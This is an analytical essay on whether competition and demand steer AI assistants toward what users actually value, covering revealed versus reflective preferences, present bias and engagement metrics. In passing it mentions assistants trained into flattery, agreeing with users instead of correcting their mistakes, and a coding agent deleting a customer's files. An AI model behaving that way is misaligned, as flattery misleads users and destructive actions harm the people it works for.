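# Whether market demand reliably steers AI products toward what users value

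## The claim that demand steers AI products toward what users value

Artificial intelligence (AI) assistants are programs that answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks. A handful of companies make the leading assistants and compete for customers. Some people expect this competition to ensure, or mostly ensure, that the assistants serve their users well. They reason that a company whose assistant serves people badly will lose them to a rival, so companies have a strong incentive to find out what users value and build it.

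This claim applies an old expectation in economics, with a fairly precise mechanism, to a new product. If more people want waterproof boots than bootmakers supply, shops sell out, the price rises, and waterproof boots become more profitable to make than leaky ones. Existing makers switch to waterproof boots, and the profit attracts new makers, which brings the price back down. A maker who keeps producing leaky boots loses customers and eventually closes. This process needs no central direction, and it works even if bootmakers don't care whether their customers' feet stay dry.

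### Where the idea comes from

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production" and that the producer's interest deserves attention only so far as it promotes the consumer's. He thought this too obvious to need proof. Smith was describing what production is for, not predicting that producers would serve consumers. In the same passage, which Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on consumption as the only end and purpose of production* reprints, he complained that mercantilism, the protectionist trade policy of his day, almost always sacrificed consumers' interests to those of producers.

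The phrase "consumer sovereignty" came later, from *Economists and the Public* (1936) by William Harold Hutt, an economist at the University of Cape Town. Today it usually means that buyers' choices decide, and should decide, what companies produce. Hutt's own definition, quoted by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), is more political: the consumer is sovereign so long as he has not, as a citizen, given the state his "power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)" for authoritarian use. Hutt added on the next page that economists can measure the achievements of production only by how far they are "a response to consumers' will", a line reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2019).

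Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, traced the history of the term "consumers' sovereignty" and found that Hutt paid only passing attention to consumer welfare or market efficiency. Hutt was interested in who holds power in a free society. Desmarais-Tremblay (2020), in *W.H. Hutt and the conceptualization of consumers’ sovereignty*, likewise reads the idea as a norm for comparing economic systems, one that Hutt tied to individual freedom and liberal democracy. Murray Rothbard, though a supporter of free markets, criticized the phrase in the text that appears online as the Mises Institute's *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty*. He called it a "metaphorical shibboleth" and objected that writers used it as an ideal by which to fault real markets.

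So anyone who leans on consumer sovereignty to defend the market in AI assistants can get from Hutt an argument that users *ought* to decide what companies build. Whether users will then get what they value is a further claim, and it needs its own support. (Sovereigns do sometimes choose badly.)

Much of that support comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among separate people in bits that often contradict each other. Much of it is mundane, such as which machine is idle or which steamer is sailing half empty. Hayek used tin to show how people coordinate anyway. When a new use for tin turns up or a source of supply disappears, the price rises. Tens of thousands of users then economize on tin, and others bring in substitutes, though hardly any of them know which of the two things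 happened. They only need to know that tin is now harder to get, which they can tell from the price. A central planner would have to work from statistics instead, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, even though those differences may matter for the decision.

Hayek's tin example is about scarcity, though. A higher price shows that somebody wants tin more urgently than before, but not whether the cans are any good or whether the buyer will be glad of the purchase. Hayek also noted that prices work less well as they become more rigid, although other terms of the contract then do some of the adjusting. Both points matter for a product that most users get at a fixed price of zero.

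### How companies make and sell AI assistants

A company first trains a large neural network to predict text, which takes enormous computing power. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. In the next stage, post-training, people or other models grade the model's answers. The grades feed into a reward signal, a score used to make the model more likely to give highly scored answers. This second stage heavily influences how long the answers are, how readily the model agrees, when it refuses, and whether it asks before acting. The company can also keep adjusting the model after release, so an assistant may behave differently next month for a subscriber who bought nothing new.

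Companies offer AI products in four main ways. Free tiers usually limit use. Subscriptions charge a flat monthly fee. Pay-per-use access, which software developers mostly buy, charges by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Company contracts cover a whole workforce. OpenAI offers ChatGPT, the most widely used AI assistant, in all four ways. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists the individual plans as Free, Go, Plus and Pro, and the company also sells business and enterprise plans.

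ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. OpenAI announced its billionth active user in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and by early December the weekly figure was about 1.2 billion. Just over 100 million of them, or roughly one in twelve, pay, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). The number of paying users has grown very fast, by about 70% since February. OpenAI reported 50 million subscribers then, but Faisal points out that this figure left out business plans. OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users at the time, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief relaying Bloomberg.

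These ways of selling give the company very different information. A developer who pays by use can move some requests to a rival's model in an afternoon, and the seller sees the drop at once. A subscriber decides once a month whether to renew, and a cancellation doesn't come with a reason. With a company contract, a manager or purchasing department often makes the decision, while other people use the product. The 1.1 billion or so people who pay nothing give the company no information through prices. Instead, it has a record of how often they come back, how long they stay, and which answers they rate well. Hayek's "other terms of the contract" can adjust here too (message limits, advertising, access to the better model), but this is very different from his example of the tin market.

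### The argument for market steering

Supporters of the market can make a good case that AI assistants are especially easy for demand to steer. The public worries that an assistant won't do what its user wants, and doing what its user wants is all the company is selling. With many other goods, the public worries about a side effect. A factory's customers get their steel whether or not the river is clean, so competition over steel does nothing for the river. But an assistant that ignores instructions, makes things up or pursues some purpose of its own is a bad product, and a company whose coding agent deletes a customer's files loses the contract.

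Companies advertise their AI products as serving what users value. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents its new always-on assistants, called dots, as helpers that learn what matters to the user and get things done "your way". In one example, a dot notices that a television the user recently bought has dropped in price by $300 and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. A company's revenue from such an assistant depends on the assistant understanding what the user wants and asking before it acts.

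A supporter could add that nobody at the company knows what 1.2 billion people value. A lawyer in Lagos and a teenager in Lyon want different things from an assistant, and each knows things about their own situation that no designer could write down. If the company guesses wrong, people leave, and the company learns something it could not have predicted.

A weak product hurt its maker's revenue growth as recently as the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models to a cool reception. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company ended November with revenue of about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its own expectations. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred a rival's for coding, though he praised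 its ability to operate a computer. Meanwhile, Google's latest model was gaining share, and Amazon had just released its first open model, which outsiders can download and run themselves. OpenAI's revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, and insiders attributed the stall to customers not increasing their spending.

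The episode is a decent example of disappointed customers, an alert rival and a new entrant all putting pressure on a market leader within weeks. However, the figures are uncertain. They come from anonymous sources, and as Forlini notes, annualized revenue is an informal measure that stretches a short period over twelve months. The signals are also mixed. OpenAI was announcing its 100 million subscribers in the week of the bad revenue news, and it said its enterprise revenue rate had doubled in the third quarter. The company also can't tell from flat revenue what customers disliked, and would have to read what the testers wrote to find out. The complaint that made the news was about coding, where users find out quickly whether the product works, so the episode is weaker evidence about qualities that users can't check.

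### The seven premises

The argument has more parts than it first appears to. Spelled out, it needs something like the following.

1. Users' choices show what they value. Economists call the wants they infer from a person's choices *revealed preferences*. A person who talks to an assistant until three every morning has revealed a preference for doing so, and might still, after a good night's sleep and some thought, wish to stop.
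2. Companies measure those choices well and act on them. No company observes wants directly. It observes *demand signals*, the traces that choices leave behind, such as purchases, ratings, return visits and cancellations. A thumbs-up for a correct answer and a thumbs-up for a flattering one look identical in the data.
3. Users can judge quality. They can usually tell whether a recipe worked. If the assistant misreads a lease or a blood test, they may never find out.
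4. Rivalry rewards the provider that serves users better. Having several providers is not obviously enough for this, since they might all cut the same corner, and economists and computer scientists have begun to prove formal results on when competition does the job.
5. Discontented users can leave or make themselves heard. Leaving has a price, the *switching cost*: whatever the user gives up by moving to a rival. An assistant that has spent a year learning how its user likes things done is more useful for it, and also harder to walk away from.
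6. The user is the paying customer. For about eleven in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users this is false today, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the company's advertising income is "scaling rapidly".
7. Users' wants do not come from the seller. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers create many of the wants they go on to satisfy, which he called the *dependence effect* (Hayek disagreed in print). If he was right, a company that gives people what they want may only be following its own lead.

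The first premise has content only if "value" means something that people's choices could miss. If people value whatever they choose, the premise is true by definition, and the argument shows only that demand steers products toward what people choose, which nobody doubted. The natural candidate for a more substantial meaning is a person's *reflective preference*, which is what they would endorse wanting after informed and unhurried thought.

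Most of the seven premises hold to a degree, for some users and some tasks, and one can partly make up for another. A patient who can't assess a medical answer may know a nurse who can, or may read a review by somebody who tested the assistant on a thousand such questions. Multiplying the premises' probabilities leaves this out. If each had a 90% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, the chance that all seven were true would be 48%. That figure understates the case for the market in this respect, though it overstates it in another.

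But some of the premises make the outcome worse when they hold and others don't. If users' choices are a poor guide to what they value, a company that measures those choices well will move its product away from users' values faster than a company that measures them badly. Strong competition adds to the problem, because a company that doesn't follow users' choices loses customers to one that does.

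### How strong a claim, and how reliable

People who say that the market will sort this out can mean at least three things, and "reliably" asks something different of each.

The strongest version of the claim is that demand steers AI products perfectly. To be reliable in this sense, steering would have to work for every quality of the product and every kind of user, and all seven premises would have to hold in full, so one lasting counterexample would refute it. Few economists would accept this version, and Hayek didn't. He wrote that the adjustments prices bring about are probably never perfect, and he marvelled that people move in the right direction at all. The perfect version survives mostly in unreflective remarks such as "if people didn't like it, they wouldn't use it".

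A more serious position is that demand steers better than any available alternative. Hayek similarly defended the price system by arguing that "nobody has yet succeeded in designing an alternative system" which keeps the features even its critics prize, such as people's freedom to choose their own pursuits. On this view, "reliably" means that demand consistently does better than the alternatives, across products and over years. A list of market failures can't refute the position by itself, because the critic also has to show that something else would have done better. Regulators have little of the scattered knowledge Hayek described. An official trying to set the right level of warmth in a chatbot's tone, for example, would probably do worse than the users.

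Hayek compared markets with the central planning of a whole economy, which hardly anyone proposes for AI assistants. The realistic options include a legal duty of care, outside audits, professional standards like those that bind doctors, and written principles that a company keeps to even when user data favor something else. All of these leave the market in place. Showing that markets work better than central planning does not show that a market alone works better than a market with an audit requirement. That comparison has to be made case by case.

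The most modest version of the claim is that demand steers products well on only some qualities. Speed, price and whether the code runs are good candidates because users notice these quickly, bear the consequences themselves and can compare rivals. Accuracy on questions the user can't check is a much worse candidate, and so are effects that take months to appear or that fall on other people. For demand to count as reliable in this sense, it must be possible to say *in advance* which qualities it steers well, and the list must hold across companies and from year to year. Otherwise no counterexample could refute the claim, since any quality on which demand failed could be dropped from the list.

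Even if the sorting holds, competition pulls a company's limited staff, computing power and attention toward the qualities customers notice and away from those they don't. Sometimes training that improves one kind of quality directly worsens the other. If users rate an assistant higher when it stops correcting their mistakes, demand will make it more pleasant but less accurate.

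## What users choose, what they say they want, and what they endorse on reflection

A hypothetical student in a statistics course tells her AI assistant on Monday morning that she wants to learn the material, and asks it for hints only. At eleven that night, with a problem set due, she pastes in the questions and asks for finished answers. She does the same on most nights for the rest of the term. The answers are good, and she keeps renewing her subscription.

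The argument for market steering first assumes that users' choices show what they value. If so, the student values finished answers, and the company serves her well by making them faster and more polished. What she said on Monday morning suggests otherwise. Both may be poor evidence, and what she values may be whatever she would endorse wanting if she knew more and took her time. These are her revealed, stated and reflective preferences. For most purchases, such as a stapler, the three agree and the premise is harmless. The premise becomes less reliable the more they differ.

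### Inferring preferences from choices

The modern theory of revealed preference began with the economist Paul Samuelson's *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). Earlier economists had explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a good gives. Samuelson thought this explanation had become circular because economists no longer treated utility as something a psychologist could find, and their only evidence for it was the purchase. He proposed starting from choices alone and requiring them to be consistent. Under this requirement, a person who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another doesn't buy the other when they could still afford the first.

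Economists now call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. Let p·x be the cost of bundle x at prices p. Suppose a person buys x at prices p when a different bundle y would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x). If they buy y at prices q, the axiom requires that x cost more than y at those prices (q·x > q·y), so they bought y only because x had become too expensive.

Suppose the student's plan gives her ten credits a week to spend on explanations and finished answers. In the first week, an explanation costs one credit and an answer costs two. She spends all ten credits on two explanations and four answers, passing up four explanations and two answers, which would have cost only eight. In the second week, the company swaps the two prices. If she now takes one explanation and eight answers, she satisfies the axiom, because that bundle would have cost seventeen credits the week before.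 If she takes four explanations and two answers, she violates it, because she has picked the bundle she passed up before, even though her first bundle would now cost only eight credits.

The axiom is easy to satisfy because it only requires a user's choices to be consistent with one another. A student who spends every credit on finished answers, all term and at any price, satisfies it even if she later regrets it.

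Samuelson deliberately designed revealed preference theory to do without any account of what goes on in people's heads. Older theories started from a preference, such as a preference for more pleasure, and derived choices from it. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, revealed preference theory starts from choices and uses a preference ordering only as a formal way to represent them. Inferring that someone values what she chose therefore needs support from outside the theory.

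### What a choice leaves out

The economist Amartya Sen spent much of the 1970s arguing that it is a large step from what people choose to what is good for them. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he pointed out that if economists define utility by what a person chooses, then anyone who chooses consistently is maximizing their own utility, whether they are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". He called this "a remarkably mute theory". The result follows from the definition, so it can't be evidence that people get what is good for them.

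The theory is testable, since observers could in principle catch people choosing inconsistently, but Sen noted that this is hard to do outside a laboratory. People like variety, so a single choice may be the wrong unit to study, and when time passes between two choices, it's difficult to tell inconsistency from a change of taste. The student who switches to explanations in the second week has technically violated the axiom, but perhaps she switched because her exam is a week closer.

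Sen's main complaint was that the approach "presumes both too little and too much": too little because there are other sources of information about what people want, such as asking them, and too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one. He had already made this case in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). An observer can infer a preference from a choice only by assuming something about the chooser's beliefs, options and motives, and different assumptions lead to quite different interpretations of the student's requests.

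A student who wants to learn may still ask an AI product for the answers to a problem set. She may think that reading a finished answer teaches her as much as working the problem out, in which case her choice reflects a mistake about studying. If the teacher grades on a curve and her classmates all hand in polished machine-written work, she may ask for answers while wishing that nobody could. She may also be acting from what Sen called commitment, which means doing something out of principle or loyalty even when it leaves one worse off. For example, she may have promised to spend the evening with her sick brother, leaving no time for the problem set.

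Motives can even lead a sensible person to break the consistency condition. In an example of Sen's, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in a bowl because taking it would be rude, but takes one when the bowl holds two. The second apple changes the guest's choice between an apple and nothing. The student might similarly have a rule against taking the most complete help available. She would then choose a hint over an outline, but choose the outline if a complete essay were also offered.

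Defenders of the theory reply that these examples misdescribe the options. "The last apple" and "an apple" are different options, and the inconsistency disappears once the observer describes them properly. That seems right, but the observer then needs to know about the guest's manners, which a record of choices doesn't contain. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, looked for versions of the axiom that are compatible with Sen's critique, so not all economists have given up on repairing it.

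*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) about programs that try to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. What people do depends both on what they want and on how good they are at getting it, and a program can't separate the two from behaviour alone. It can't even rule out that people consistently act against their preferences, and telling it to favour simpler explanations doesn't help. People reject that hypothesis because of what they already assume about how humans think. A company that infers preferences from its usage logs makes similar assumptions, even if nobody there has written them down.

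### One person, morning and night

The student's behaviour has a simpler explanation than mistaken beliefs or a sick brother, which is that the work is unpleasant and it's late.

Economists usually assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, so that each further day of delay shrinks the value of an outcome by the same proportion. This model also comes from a 1937 paper by Samuelson, although Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that the paper was primarily about how to measure utility. A person who discounts this way doesn't change their mind just because time passes. Suppose that working through the problems takes the student 6 units of effort tonight and brings her 10 units of benefit at the exam, while asking for the answers takes no effort and brings no benefit. If she discounts the exam by a tenth, the work is worth 9 −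 6 = 3 to her at night. In the morning, both the effort and the exam are half a day further off, so she discounts both by the same additional proportion and still prefers to do the work.

A *present-biased* person also applies an extra discount to everything that isn't happening right now. Economists write the extra factor as β. Let β be one half and, to keep the sums short, leave out ordinary discounting. In the morning, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so she halves both:

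½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2

She plans to do the work. At eleven at night the effort is immediate, so she counts it in full, but still halves the benefit:

½ × 10 − 6 = −1

She asks for the answers, reversing the choice she made at breakfast, because the effort is now immediate instead of hours away. She has learned nothing new since then, and the problems and the exam are the same.

The one half is only for illustration, and it makes present bias look more powerful than it may be. With these costs and benefits she reverses her choice only if β is below 0.6. If β were 0.9, she would reverse only when the effort cost between 9 and 10 units, which is to say when the work was barely worth doing anyway. So mild present bias flips close calls and leaves the rest alone. But it flips them all in the same direction, toward whatever is easier now, and an assistant that can do the work in ten seconds offers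 an easier way out many times a day. (Some models of media use describe this as a conflict between two selves.)

In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, the free-market economist Murray Rothbard held that we can deduce people's specific desires only from their actions. He also rejected the assumption that a person's preferences stay the same from one action to the next. On this view, a student who chose hints in the morning and answers at night preferred each at the time, and there is no conflict to resolve. The position is coherent, but it does little to support the argument that markets move products toward something users value, because the product would move toward whatever she preferred at the moments she used it.

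A more promising reply is that the morning student can act too. She could pay for a setting that withholds finished answers until she has tried each problem. That would also be a choice, and it would reveal her morning preference. A company that sold this setting could learn something from the number of buyers that it can't learn from requests made at eleven at night. But the setting would work only if she couldn't get around it, and she could easily switch to another company's assistant.

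### Wanting to want

Present bias shows that a person's choices can conflict, but it takes an account of reflective preference to show that the morning choice is the one that counts. Philosophers have offered several such accounts.

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A student may want an AI to give her finished answers and also want to learn. In Frankfurt's terms, both are first-order desires. She may also have a second-order desire, which is to have the desire to learn be the one that moves her to act. If she is moved by the desire for answers instead, she acts against her own will in a recognizable sense. Frankfurt's example was a drug addict who hates the addiction and takes the drug anyway. He contrasted this person with a "wanton", who has the same cravings but doesn't care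 which desire moves him to act. The two might buy the same amount of the drug, so a seller couldn't tell them apart by their purchases.

Sen suggested a similar idea for economics, a ranking of preference rankings. The essay *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) discusses it alongside his account of commitment.

Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt, in *Free Agency* (1975), that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being about another desire. The student might have absorbed her wish to be diligent from her parents and never examined it. Richard Brandt's information-based account, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests a desire by having the person bring all the relevant facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly. A desire is rational if and only if it survives this process, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. If the student pictured the exam hall clearly enough, and then the job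 in which she has to analyse data without understanding it, her taste for finished answers might fade. But a craving strong enough to survive any amount of information would also pass the test.

Full information also raises a puzzle, because a student who knew everything relevant would already know statistics and have no use for hints. Peter Railton's account in *Moral Realism* (1986) avoids this by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual, less informed person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated without realizing it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Similarly, the student's better-informed self doesn't need the hints but might well want her to ask for them.

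A student who uses an AI product to get answers to her coursework may, on reflection and with better information, still endorse that choice if the course is compulsory, she will never use the material, and she spends the time she saves on work she cares about. Reflective preferences don't always favor what seems wholesome. This makes them more plausible as an account of what a person values, but also hard to observe, because two students with identical usage histories can have opposite reflective preferences.

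### Whether people are better at choosing or at saying

A supporter of revealed preference can accept most of this and still ask what the alternative is. People's descriptions of what they want are often vague or wrong, but when they choose, they at least have to give something up.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared how well AI agents could predict people's choices from their earlier choices and from their written instructions. With real money at stake, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They then made their own choices in 13 new but similar pairs. An AI agent that had seen only a person's earlier choices predicted the new ones correctly 74% of the time, and an agent that had seen only the written instructions did so 71% of the time.

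The gap is small, but an agent needed as few as two earlier choices to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions. The two choices had to be informative, either between lotteries of similar value or from a set designed to expose a well-known inconsistency. (Many people prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller, although both chances have been divided by four.) Two easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better, were not enough. An agent that knew nothing about the person scored 65%. The full set of choices added nine percentage points to that, and the instructions added six.

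Much of the difference came from how people wrote. Their instructions averaged 239 characters. When Ellis and Huang had an AI model describe each person's preferences from the 13 choices, the descriptions were more than six times as long, and an agent using them scored 73%. Written descriptions can therefore convey people's preferences, but people struggle to write them. They also struggled to judge which method suited them. When one agent did better than the other, 56% of people chose to rely on the better one, which is not significantly different from chance.

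This is good evidence that people's choices predict their later choices. But the experiment tested predictions only against what people chose next, and didn't ask whether they endorsed those choices on reflection. This hardly matters for lotteries, since few people wish they had a different attitude to a 20% chance. It would matter a great deal for the student. An agent would predict her third evening correctly from the previous two, but wrongly from her Monday instructions. By the experiment's measure, her instructions would count as a failure of communication, even though they might be the best evidence anyone has of what she values. Ellis and Huang name present bias as a topic for future research, and note that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases.

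When a user's choices and instructions conflict, companies have to favor one or the other. In a further test, Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the choices and the instructions. When these pointed to different lotteries, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. They think the difference is consistent with how the two companies train their models. If the difference carries over to homework, Anthropic's assistant would give the student's Monday request more weight than OpenAI's would, and she would have no way of knowing this.

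What people say about AI in general is even less precise. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed short statements by 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted expert consensus with sources, some wanted every side of a question so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims that they suspected models of suppressing. Among respondents who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't.

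These statements are not reflective preferences either. They averaged 40 words, and the median respondent finished the survey of about twenty questions in 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as what was at the top of people's minds, and note that people may leave out what they take for granted. The respondents were also English-speaking crowdworkers, so the sample is less diverse than its spread of countries suggests.

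The same dataset includes conversations with AI models, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked a random sample of 50. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. The models date from 2023, so the error rate is long out of date. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. These users more likely missed the errors than preferred falsehoods, which is Sen's point about beliefs again. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda, though that person may well have sincerely asked for truthfulness.

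Statements can include conditions, which gives them one advantage over choices. Respondents wrote that an AI should do something by default unless the user asks otherwise, or that it should never do it. The student could say "hints only, even if I beg", or "hints only, unless it's after ten at night and the work is due". If the student then asked for an answer at eleven at night, the company would have to give only hints under the first instruction, but could give the answer under the second if the work was due.

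### The case against looking for a true preference

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden argues that the search for what people *really* prefer is a mistake. He says that economists who want to correct people's errors imagine a rational agent inside each person, whose preferences would come out if psychology didn't get in the way. Psychologists have found no such agent. Suppose a cafeteria customer chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. The question of which she would take if the display had no influence on her may have no answer.

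Sugden would judge markets by opportunity instead. People have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for, even if their wants shift for no good reason. On this view, the student is the same responsible person all day. She can have hints in the morning and answers at night, and no economist needs to decide which choice reflects her real preferences. Her morning choice isn't obviously wiser, either, because it is easy to plan hard work when she doesn't have to do it until later.

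This is probably the best defence of the market, but it requires giving up the first premise. If there is no fact about what the student values beneath her shifting choices, demand can't steer products toward it. The remaining claim is that markets give people a wide range of opportunities. That may well be true of AI assistants, and one would test it by checking whether assistants that withhold answers are sold alongside those that supply them, rather than whether the popular ones serve their users well.

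Sugden's argument is also weaker against some accounts of reflection than others. Frankfurt's account doesn't need an inner rational agent, because the student's wish to be moved by her desire to learn is an ordinary mental state that she can report. And the lack of an answer in some cases doesn't mean there is never one. The position of the cake can decide what a nearly indifferent customer chooses, but it's much harder to believe that there is no fact about whether a gambler who has lost the family's savings would, on reflection, have wanted to stop.

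Appealing to what people would want on reflection also invites the charge of paternalism. Sen argued in later work that people in deprived or oppressive conditions adapt their wants to what they can get, so their choices understate what they have reason to value. Wants that sellers create raise a related difficulty. *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, from the IEA, a British think tank that favours free markets, warns that Sen's argument points toward "a dangerous form of paternalism". Anyone who claims to know what others would want on reflection has a ready excuse for overruling them. An AI company that made this claim would deserve particular suspicion, because it could say that its users would, on reflection, want whatever is cheapest to provide.

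That is a strong objection to letting companies or officials override people's choices, but a weaker one to using reflective preference as a standard for judging how well products serve people. One can think that the student would be better off with hints, and count the term as a failure of the product, while also thinking that she is an adult and nobody should refuse her the answers. Testing the market argument requires only the standard, because the argument predicts that products will come to serve what users value, and that prediction can be false even if nobody has the right to intervene.

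Zhi-Xuan and colleagues try to keep reflective endorsement as the standard without overruling users' choices. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, by judging each option in several respects, weighing those judgments where they can, and then deciding. The student might rate the finished answer high on speed and low on learning and honesty, and give speed the most weight on a night when she has a deadline. A classmate might make the same request because the subject bores him. If both had a free weekend, they would probably make different choices, and a company that had recorded only their requests would not predict this.

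Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think informed preferences solve everything either. Over the term, the student may stop caring about statistics and start caring about film. She hasn't become better or worse informed, so more information can't settle whether an assistant should serve the person she was in September or the one she is in December. They suggest that a general-purpose assistant should follow a standard of good assistance, which society would have to work out, rather than any one set of preferences. A good assistant would be unsure what the person wants, weigh their values against their immediate requests, and leave hard choices to them. At eleven at night, it might remind the student that she had asked for hints, ask if she wants to change that, and do as she says.

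They offer this as a direction for research and don't test it, and users might still prefer an assistant that never brings up the morning. But it suggests how a company could interpret users' choices better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models of human decisions that give more weight to choices people make after longer deliberation. A setting that the student chose on a calm Monday morning would then count for more than a request she typed in a hurry. She makes one such choice a term, though, and sends several hurried requests a night, so a company that only adds up what its users do will hardly notice the setting.

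## Time spent and return visits as measures of value

The argument for market steering also depends on companies measuring users' choices well. The easiest thing to measure is *engagement*: how long users stay, how many messages they send and how often they come back. Companies commonly use it to judge A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different users and compare their behaviour. If the users with version B stay longer, a company guided by engagement keeps version B.

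Time spent is a sensible measure of value if people spend more time on things they value more, and often they do. But people also stay because they find it hard to stop or haven't yet got what they came for, and the recorded time looks the same in each case.

### A model of a user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of the problem. In it, a user scrolls through a media feed, and the company wants only to make users happy, so nothing that goes wrong in the model comes from greed.

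The user meets a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and two selves share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it. The reflective self cares about what the user gets out of the whole visit, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's actual ones. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
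- W is the outside option: what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", as with potato chips.

If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides, and the user leaves if that self has had enough. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, allowing for the time it expects the impulsive self to waste.

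A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, the user still wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. In the second, the user has had enough but keeps going. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the phases together gives:

Expected value of a visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

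If the expected value is negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose v̄ is 3, W is 1, and p and q are both 0.5. On average, the user sees two items they want and then one they don't. The visit is worth 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 and lasts three items. The company now tests two changes. A better selection of videos raises q to 0.75, so the user finds four items worth watching instead of two. Autoplay raises p to 0.75, so the user sits through three unwanted items instead of one.

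| | q | p | Length of visit | Value of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 items | 3 |
| Better selection | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 items | 7 |
| Autoplay | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 items | 1 |

Visits lengthen from three items to five in both tests, so a company that judges by time spent would rate the two changes equally. But the first change more than doubles the value of a visit, and the second removes two thirds of it. Finer data on session length wouldn't distinguish them. With these numbers, a visit of any given length is equally likely under either change, because swapping p and q doesn't affect the total length of the two phases.

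As the company makes the feed more moreish, visits lengthen until p reaches 0.8, when they average six items and are worth nothing to the user. Beyond that point the user quits, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximizes time spent leaves the user with no gain.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping videos are often better. When they are, time spent and value can rise together for a while before diverging. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable, maximizing time comes close to maximizing value. So how well engagement measures value depends on the product, and a company can't determine this from session lengths alone.

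### Evidence that could tell the cases apart

A company could ask people how they feel about the time they just spent. In the example, users who got the better selection would be happier the longer they stayed, and a ten-item visit would leave them about 14.5 units better off on average. Under autoplay, satisfaction would peak at around three items and then fall, and a ten-item visit would leave users about 1.5 units worse off than if they had stayed away. Surveys produce far less data than usage logs, but the company would need only enough answers to tell which kind of product it has.

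A company could also count how many people visit. For a busier user with a W of 1.5, the same formula gives a visit a value of 1.5 before the tests. The better selection raises that to 4.5, but autoplay lowers it to −1.5, and the user stops coming. Longer visits by fewer people are therefore a warning sign, which a company will miss if it averages only over people who visit.

Break reminders provide a third kind of evidence, because they give people who are merely hooked a chance to leave but make little difference to people who are still interested. If reminders shorten visits a lot, many of the minutes they cut were probably unwanted.

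All three tests assume that products should satisfy the preferences people have on reflection. Sugden would object to this assumption because he doubts that people have true preferences underlying their choices.

### What studies of social media found

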